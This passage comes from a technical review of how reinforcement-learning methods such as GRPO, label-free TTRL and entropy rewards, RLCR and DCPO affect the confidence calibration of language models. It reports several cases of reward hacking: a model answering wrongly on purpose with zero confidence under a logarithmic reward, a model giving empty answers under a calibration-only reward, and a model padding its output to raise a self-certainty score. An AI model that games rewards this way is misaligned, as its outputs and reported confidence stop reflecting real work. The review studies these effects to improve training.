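The mean confidence figures are also inconsistent with the table. By the limit in the last column, mean confidence on these five sets was at most 0.85 after GRPO, not 0.98. The higher figures may come from other questions, such as those used in training, or from another way of combining token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of 1,000 tokens, as the paper's definition implies, would give 0.98 only if they averaged about 0.99998.

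The evidence for harm is stronger in AUROC. For stated confidence, AUROC fell on all five sets, including to 0.475 on MATH-500, slightly worse than guessing. For sequence probability, it fell on four of the five. Some of the decline may be because training fixed the easier mistakes and left the harder ones. But even in this study, GRPO didn't always make confidence less informative. After separate training on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three programming tests, from 0.659 to 0.788 on one of them.

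Ma and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token probabilities. Its average AUROC was only 0.575, which they interpret as a sign that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations. But plain sequence probability reached 0.749, so the token probabilities still contained useful information that the classifier failed to extract.

### Why studies of reinforcement learning disagree

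Broad claims that reinforcement learning harms calibration often combine different kinds of training. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour consistently, cites two studies for such a claim, one of which is about RLHF. The disagreement is narrower among studies of the same kind of training. Ma and colleagues' results conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning improved the stated confidence of distilled reasoning models.

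| | Ma and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Stated confidence and sequence probability | Stated confidence |
| Starting model | Qwen3-8B with thinking off | R1 distillations of Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B |
| Training data | Mathematics and programming, in separate runs | Programming (14B) or mathematics (32B) |
| Test questions | Mathematics and programming | Mathematics, science, logic and facts |
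| Length limit | 3,000 tokens in training | 32,000 tokens in testing |
| ECE of stated confidence | Lower on all five mathematics sets | Lower in all 12 comparisons |
| AUROC of stated confidence | Lower on all five mathematics sets | Higher in 9 of 12 comparisons |

The two studies agree on ECE but not on AUROC. The choice of confidence signal can't explain the difference in AUROC, because both studies measured stated confidence. The test questions can't fully explain it either, because both studies used AIME problems, and AUROC on those problems fell in Ma's study but rose in Zeng's. Nor can the subject of the training data, because Zeng's 32B model also trained on mathematics.

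Zeng's ECE result is less robust than it appears in the table. When a second prompt asked for confidence after the model had answered, the 14B model trained with reinforcement learning had a higher ECE than its distilled parent on all four sets of reasoning questions. The paper's statement that such models are consistently best calibrated with every prompt is wrong for the smaller model. The 32B model kept its advantage on three of the four sets.

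The difference in starting models most plausibly explains the conflicting AUROC results. Zeng's models already wrote long traces in which they considered alternatives and checked their work, and Yoon and colleagues found that confidence depends on this kind of text. Reinforcement learning could have made those checks more useful. Ma's model answered in its non-thinking mode, within a limit of 3,000 tokens, so it had less room to find evidence against its own answer. Training one distilled model with short and long token limits, and changing nothing else, would test this explanation.

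Entropy may also contribute. Ma's run used the higher limit of 28% that prevented entropy collapse in Jin's experiments, but the variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Either the setting doesn't work equally well for every model, or confidence scores can cluster without entropy collapsing. Zeng's team compared finished models from different developers, so they couldn't vary such settings.

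None of these mechanisms explains why Zeng's 32B model became less confident on AIME. A reward that ignores stated confidence does not push it down, and concentration should, if anything, have raised it.

Two studies from 2026 tracked several measures during training, though both rewarded good calibration, either alongside correct answers or instead of them. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, ECE and Brier scores improved during training while AUROC got worse, the same pattern as in Ma's results. The models used few distinct confidence values for each question, which limits how finely they can rank their answers.

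*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. The models' confidence first began to track how consistent their answers were. On two of the datasets, their confidence later tracked accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to new questions. If stated confidence also follows consistency in ordinary RLVR, training that makes a model repeat the same wrong answer would also make it sound surer of that answer. Measuring stated confidence and consistency on the same questions throughout a run that rewards only correctness would show whether the two rise together.

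## Training without labels on the model's own confidence

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics without using correct answers, by rewarding the model for being certain. The reward raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, so this training tends to turn an underconfident model into an overconfident one. Few studies measure calibration directly, and most of the evidence comes from accuracy and agreement.

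### Three rewards that need no answers

Label-free methods keep the usual reinforcement learning loop but calculate the rewards from the model's own output.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_i(j)\bigr)$$

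Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the attempt, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. Self-certainty is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy instead:

$$r(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} p_i(j)\log p_i(j)$$

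This reward is zero when the model is completely sure of every token and negative otherwise. Other versions of the method average over tokens instead of summing.

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the test questions without their answers, using agreement among the model's attempts as the reward. The model makes 64 attempts at each question. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The update uses 32 of the 64 attempts.

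The table shows one training step in an invented example with a vocabulary of four tokens. Each attempt has the same probabilities at every token position, and the entropy is averaged over tokens. GRPO's scores are in brackets.

| Attempt | Answer | Token probabilities | Self-certainty (score) | Negative entropy (score) | Majority reward (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 (−0.48) | −0.94 (−0.26) | 1 (+0.71) |
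| B | 12 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.05 (−0.91) | −1.33 (−1.07) | 1 (+0.71) |
| C | 15 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 (+1.39) | −0.17 (+1.33) | 0 (−1.41) |

The two certainty rewards make attempt C more likely, while the majority reward favours A and B. None of the scores depends on whether the correct answer is 12 or 15.

### Gains compared with labelled training

Zhao's team trained Qwen2.5 base models on 7,500 competition problems, and the 3B model made seven attempts at each. They also tested a majority reward. Agarwal's team used 35,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

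| Reward | Starting model | Test | Before | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| | | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Majority | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| | | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| | | MATH-500 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics sets | 24.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
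| Negative entropy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 40.6 | 41.0 | 52.0 |

The labelled method is GRPO except in the last row, which uses RLOO. Label-free training nearly matched or beat GRPO with the Qwen models, but it achieved almost nothing with Llama.

Agarwal and colleagues' comparison with GRPO makes their entropy method look a little too good. The method builds on RLOO, which reached 43.9% with labels on the same five sets. Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to decide when to stop each run, which normally requires correct answers and hides any later decline.

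TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its learning curve stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the same questions. TTRL also raised the AIME accuracy of a reasoning model, an 8B distillation of R1, from 51.7% to 69.2%. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had started barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its votes contained little information.

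Much of the early gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and found that, before training, a 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. A lack of mathematical skill wouldn't produce that pattern. The model averaged more than 2,300 tokens on the easiest problems, with a limit of 3,072, so it may often have failed to reach a usable answer. After training, it solved 71.2% of these problems and averaged 624 tokens on them. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the early improvement under certainty rewards mainly to better instruction-following.

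### From underconfident to overconfident

Suppose a model answers ten questions that each have two possible answers. On seven of them it gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and on the other three it gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%. A single sampled answer is right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). The answer with the higher probability is right on 70% of the questions, but its probability is only 60%, so the model is underconfident by 10 points.

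Training on the majority answer makes the likelier answer more likely on every question:

| | Before training | Partway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence gap | −10 points | 0 | +30 points |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of one sampled answer | 54% | 58% | 70% |

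Calibration improves at first and is perfect when confidence reaches 70%. But stopping training there would give up 12 of the 16 points of accuracy it can add, and without labels nobody would know when to stop.

The final model needs only one sample to give the answer that a majority vote of many samples would have given before training. This saves compute, but training also removes any useful differences in confidence. If the model had started out 90% sure of some answers and 55% sure of others, it would end up 100% sure of them all.

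He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how this happens. If $p$ is the current probability of the majority answer, and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for changing the model, a fully optimized update gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates cover only part of each step. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100%, assuming that the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress.

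The proof uses a penalty measured from the latest version of the model. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the probability at 80% in this example. In practice the difference would hardly matter, because at a typical penalty weight such as $\beta = 0.005$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$.

Zuo's figures for AIME resemble the two-answer example. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts on average, but that answer was right on about 37% of the problems. Judged by agreement, the model was underconfident by about 20 points. After training, 40.2% of its answers were right. If agreement had reached 100%, the model would have been overconfident by about 60 points on AIME and 17 points on MATH-500.

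### Why a wrong vote can look harmless

Zuo and colleagues suggest why TTRL improves accuracy on AIME even though the majority answer is usually wrong. They found that 92% of individual rewards were correct at the start of training. When the model's answers vary widely, most wrong answers also differ from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly receive no reward. The team calls this a "lucky hit".

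But this figure does not reflect the harm done by the incorrect rewards. Suppose that in 20 attempts, three give the wrong answer 40, two give the right answer 42, and the other 15 all give different wrong answers. The majority reward is correct for those 15 attempts, or 75% of the total. Yet GRPO gives each attempt that answered 40 a score of +2.38 and every other attempt, including the two correct ones, −0.42, so training on this question makes the model more confident in a wrong answer.

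The gain on AIME is therefore more likely to come from questions where the majority vote is right, and from improvements that carry over between questions. Such improvements seem to occur, because after TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Training that only sharpened the model's original preferences couldn't have exceeded that level.

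He and colleagues also saw some carry-over when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, using six problems where the rewarded attempts were mostly wrong. The model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, the model was already known to learn these two when trained on them directly, so the experiment shows that carry-over is possible, but not that it is common.

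### Collapse in longer runs

The gains often don't last. Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally peaked within about 20 steps, then declined and eventually fell below its starting level. The models also used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. This may matter for calibration because Yoon and colleagues found that hedging and backtracking help a reasoning model state suitable confidence.

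Zhao and colleagues report more stable results with self-certainty. Trained on the same problems, their 3B model stayed near its peak for two passes through the data, or more than 100 steps. The learning rate could explain the difference, because their 7B model improved briefly and then deteriorated at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ but trained smoothly at 1 × 10⁻⁶.

He et al. tested five rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems and found that careful tuning mostly delayed the decline. Even the most stable settings failed after around 1,000 steps. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards, which were averaged over tokens, encouraged repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with near certainty.

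As accuracy declined under the majority reward, agreement kept rising. He et al. define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true labels would give. This can happen only if the most common answer is wrong on almost every question and hardly any attempts give an answer that is neither the most common nor the correct one. Since agreement was also rising, the collapsed model must be close to the worst possible calibration, with nearly 100% agreement and nearly 0% accuracy.

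The starting model affects how soon this happens. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost all wrong by step 200. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled reasoning model, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout the run, probably because its votes were right more often to begin with.

### Why small training sets are safer

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports direct evidence that wrong majority votes cause collapse. The accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply, and leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable. Identifying those labels requires the true answers, so this fix can't be used in label-free training.

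Wrong votes don't always lead to collapse, though. In He and colleagues' tests, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more deteriorated. They suggest that the model can memorize a few answers without changing much else. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to interactions between problems. The updates for many problems can push the model in a shared direction. Removing that direction prevents collapse, and restoring it causes collapse again.

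One experiment by He et al. shows especially clearly that better accuracy doesn't imply better calibration. The team chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong but made up more than 40% of its attempts. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every problem, and the model's attempts were approaching full agreement. Yet the model's scores on AIME and AMC improved. A developer who looked only at those scores would have missed that training had made the model much more confident in its wrong answers on the training problems.

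### Remedies for collapse

Proposed remedies either slow the sharpening or use better information. *ECHO* (2026) limits the size of updates according to the model's confidence, so that unreliable early votes have less effect. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards useful information about less common answers, and bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers instead. Both may preserve uncertainty for longer, but neither adds outside evidence that a popular answer is wrong.

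Taking more samples solves only part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong because the sample was too small from those that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong. In the two-answer example, a vote over five samples would pick the less likely answer 32% of the time, and a vote over 64 samples about 5%. But on the three questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

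*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a failure in which a model settles on a consistent but wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) addresses this kind of failure by adding a second view of the data and making the reward less dependent on the current model. Separating the reward from the model being trained can also cause problems. When Zhao and colleagues froze the model that calculated self-certainty, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to raise its score by adding an extra problem that was already solved. A reward based only on the final answer is less vulnerable to this.

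Outside checks can correct a wrong answer that the model gives often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to test answers, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes getting true labels for some questions. He et al. had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Accuracy kept improving, and for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B it rose from above 60% to above 80%.

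Label-free training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that the chance of finding a right answer among several attempts falls during this training. In the two-answer example, the chance of seeing the right answer at least once in five samples drops from 97% to 70%. *MS-TTRL* (2026) found that, on tasks with several right answers, TTRL sometimes reached nearly perfect accuracy while giving almost the same answer every time. Such a model is less useful to someone who wants alternatives, but it isn't overconfident, since its answer is right.

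### Direct measurements of confidence

In one of the few direct comparisons of confidence after training with and without labels, Zhao and colleagues measured the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH-500. Training with self-certainty as the reward separated right answers from wrong ones better than GRPO with labels, and it produced higher self-certainty overall. The first result is about how well confidence ranks answers, because they used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic equals AUROC multiplied by the number of right–wrong pairs.

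This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because self-certainty isn't a probability. The measurement also comes from a short, stable run, and the ranking could get worse in a longer one as all the scores rise.

*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adapts a model's confidence on unlabelled test questions and measures the result with ECE. Because the training aims at calibration, it can't show the effect of rewarding certainty alone.

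A clearer test would train two copies of the same model, one with labels and one without, and track accuracy, agreement and stated confidence on new questions. The labelled run is necessary because Ma and colleagues found that token-level confidence also rises under ordinary GRPO. The test would measure stated confidence separately because neither these rewards nor those in ordinary RLVR depend on it, so it may not rise with agreement.

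### When the model already knows the answer

Supporters of these methods say the training brings out ability the model already has. Results from He and colleagues mostly support this. They trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using an entropy reward, and its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports gains in mathematics, logic and coding from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates. Its 7B model had been pretrained on carefully decontaminated data, so memorized test answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

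If training only sharpens the model's existing preferences, accuracy ends up equal to the share of questions on which its most likely answer is right. Accuracy therefore improves whenever the most likely answer is right more often than a random sample. With two possible answers and the same confidence on every question, the most likely answer must be right more than half the time. The required share is lower when wrong answers are scattered across many options. On AIME, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a single attempt.

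Under the same assumption, the model's confidence ends up at 100%, so the overconfidence gap equals the share of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong. The defence justifies relying on the trained model only if the most likely answer is usually right, and good calibration requires that answer to be right almost always.

That condition is more plausible for school mathematics than for questions where a model has systematic misconceptions. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method works best when confidence tracks correctness. They expected confidence not to track correctness on a test of predicting individual people's values, and their three entropy methods raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on it by at most 0.4 points, from 65.9% to 66.3%.

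## Rewards that score confidence as well as correctness

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers removes much of the calibration error that ordinary RLVR leaves, usually with little loss of accuracy. The remaining error is larger on unfamiliar questions. The training can also fail if the model almost never states low confidence beforehand.

### How the reward works

In ordinary RLVR, the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness $y$ (1 or 0) minus the squared error of the confidence:

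$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, they earn 0.19 and −0.01. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best report is therefore $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and reporting 1 earns 0.40. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

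This second property depends on the correctness term. Without it, the best average reward would be $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be either right or wrong. A model can make sure it is wrong much more easily than it can make sure it is right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model's whole response on the calibration term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

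### Why a logarithmic penalty can backfire

The logarithmic score, which Bereket and Leskovec used as a reward, also gives honest reports the highest average reward. Here it adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The problem is how it affects the model's choice of answer. The table shows the average reward for reporting the true probability under each rule.

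| Chance of being right | Squared-error reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

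Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which each of five options had a different, hidden probability. The model saw up to five draws and had to predict the next one, or it could answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. With the squared-error reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it answered −1 nearly every time and its accuracy was zero.

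The prompt had described this exploit, which made it easy to find. In training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, the logarithmic reward caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared-error reward, and ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.03. The model probably still had an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, since two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one of the paragraphs needed, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries.

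### Accuracy and calibration compared with ordinary RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions and, in separate runs, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the resulting models' stated confidence on similar questions and on five or six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia and graduate-level science.

| Training | Model | Similar questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
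|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

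RLCR and RLVR reached similar accuracy, so RLCR's lower ECE must come from confidence that better matches its accuracy. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that the RLVR model was almost 100% confident on HotpotQA, while the RLCR model's mean confidence was at most about 65%. RLCR's higher AUROC means that it did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount.

An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on new tasks is still high, and the RLCR model's confidence scores on those tasks were often inconsistent. When a question has one right answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

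A second 7B model, trained to predict the RLVR model's mistakes, was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR on questions similar to its training data, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics. On new tasks it was worse calibrated than RLCR, especially after training on mathematics (0.33 against 0.25). This approach also requires running two models instead of one.

### Does reasoning about uncertainty help?

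RLCR also prompts the model to analyse what could be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA models with and without this analysis to separate its effect from that of the reward.

| Reward | Uncertainty analysis | Tokens on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
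| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Changing the reward lowered ECE by 0.18 to 0.31, and adding the analysis lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07. The RLCR model produced the analysis throughout training and skipped it only in the test, so the experiment can't show whether training without it would work as well.

The table also weakens the paper's claim that RLVR harms calibration on new tasks. ECE on those tasks rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after RLVR, but it was only 0.39 when the RLVR model wrote an uncertainty analysis. The researchers asked the untrained model for its confidence in the original prompt, whereas they got the RLVR model's confidence by adding a sentence after its answer. This difference in method may explain part of the apparent harm.

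### Training confidence separately from the answer

The logarithmic reward is safe if the model can't change its answer to suit its confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has a chat model answer first, then treats the answer as fixed and applies the reward only to the confidence that follows. The paper also caps the penalty to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

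On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Using agreement among several samples as the confidence measure gave an AUROC of 0.821. The improvement partly transferred to medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ECE did not improve, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

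Ma and colleagues found that GRPO made stated confidence worse at ranking answers. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), trains answers and confidence at the same time but with separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the tokens before the marker, and the reward for accurate confidence applies only to those after it.

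The confidence target is the average of the attempt's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of attempts at the same question that were right. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. Using the group's share makes the target less noisy, and using the attempt's result trains the model to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones.

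These are the averages for stated confidence over five sets of mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-8B with thinking off:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched the 60.4% accuracy that GRPO reached when the prompt didn't ask for confidence. The fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 makes DCPO look a little better than it is, because accuracy rose by 14 points in the same comparison. That rise would account for nearly half of the fall even if confidence had not changed. RLCR reached almost the same ECE. DCPO's main advantages in this study were higher accuracy and better ranking. Its AUROC on the 2025 AIME was 0.951, compared with 0.621 for RLCR, though that exam has only 30 problems.

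DCPO's confidence reward has its own weakness, because it uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of the model's eight attempts are correct, but the model can't tell which. The target is 0.875 for the correct attempts and 0.375 for the other two. Reporting 0.875 every time minimizes the average absolute error, although each attempt has a 75% chance of being correct. With squared error, the best report would be 0.75. The paper's proof that the method gives calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the team used.

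### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues designed DCPO around the claim that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. They write the calibration loss for a question as $\ell(c, a)$, where $c$ is the model's mean confidence and $a$ is its accuracy. If right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, an update that makes right answers more frequent also raises $c$. They argue that this worsens calibration in an overconfident model.

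But their derivation holds $a$ fixed in calculating the calibration gradient, even though the accuracy update is meant to raise $a$. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 92% when right and 87% when wrong. Its mean confidence is 90%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. If training makes it right 70% of the time, its mean confidence rises to 90.5% and the gap shrinks to 20.5 points. The derivation includes the half-point rise in confidence but omits the ten-point rise in accuracy.

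With the squared loss $(c-a)^2$ and both terms included, the product of the two gradients, measured in the same way as in the paper, becomes

$$2(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,\bigl[1-(c_{\text{right}}-c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr]$$

Here $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the mean confidences in right and wrong answers. Their difference can't exceed 1, so the product is never negative for an overconfident model. Raising such a model's accuracy therefore improves its calibration or leaves it unchanged. The claimed conflict arises only if training treats accuracy as a constant target.

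Ma's team found that merging DCPO's two rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. But RLCR also uses a single reward, and its ECE was 0.139, so merging the rewards can't fully explain the higher ECE.

A more plausible source of conflict is that low confidence shrinks the extra reward for being right. Under RLCR, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one with the same confidence, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools, notes that the lowest reward for a right answer is no higher than the highest reward for a wrong one. It proposes a reward of at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can offset the shrinkage. Damani and colleagues removed that division and still lost little accuracy, so the shrinkage may have only a small effect.

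### Replications

Three later or competing studies compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR on mathematics. The table also includes the original result, and all ECE values are for stated confidence.

| Study | Starting model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
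| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR lowered ECE every time. It changed accuracy by no more than about two points, except on the distilled reasoning model, which *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found to be 7 points less accurate with RLCR than with RLVR. That model's AUROC under RLCR rose from 0.51 to 0.80, so its confidence became much more informative even though its accuracy fell. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalizes high confidence in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.7% with an ECE of 0.25. Lee and Lee may have tuned their own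 method more carefully than RLCR, as any team proposing an alternative might.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also tested DCPO, which solved 64.7% of the mathematics problems, slightly fewer than RLCR, and had an ECE of 0.12. On eight other test sets, mostly factual questions, both methods had an ECE above 0.3. Training confidence after RLVR had finished, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, gave a lower ECE of 0.24 on those sets.

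### When a model never tries low confidence

The same paper explains why these rewards often achieve less than they should in theory. Before training, three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Policy-gradient updates favour what the model already writes often. If the right confidence is 30% but the model almost never writes that, training has almost nothing to reinforce. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on one mathematics set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

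*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more complete failure. Its longest run trained Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward for 437 steps. Mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031 on similar questions.

One remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a supervised warm-up called CalibSFT, which gives the model equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. It sets the levels as DCPO sets its targets, from 50 attempts at each question. It does not train the model to imitate the reasoning in wrong attempts. With this warm-up, RLCR's ECE fell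 from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the other sets, and accuracy rose slightly.

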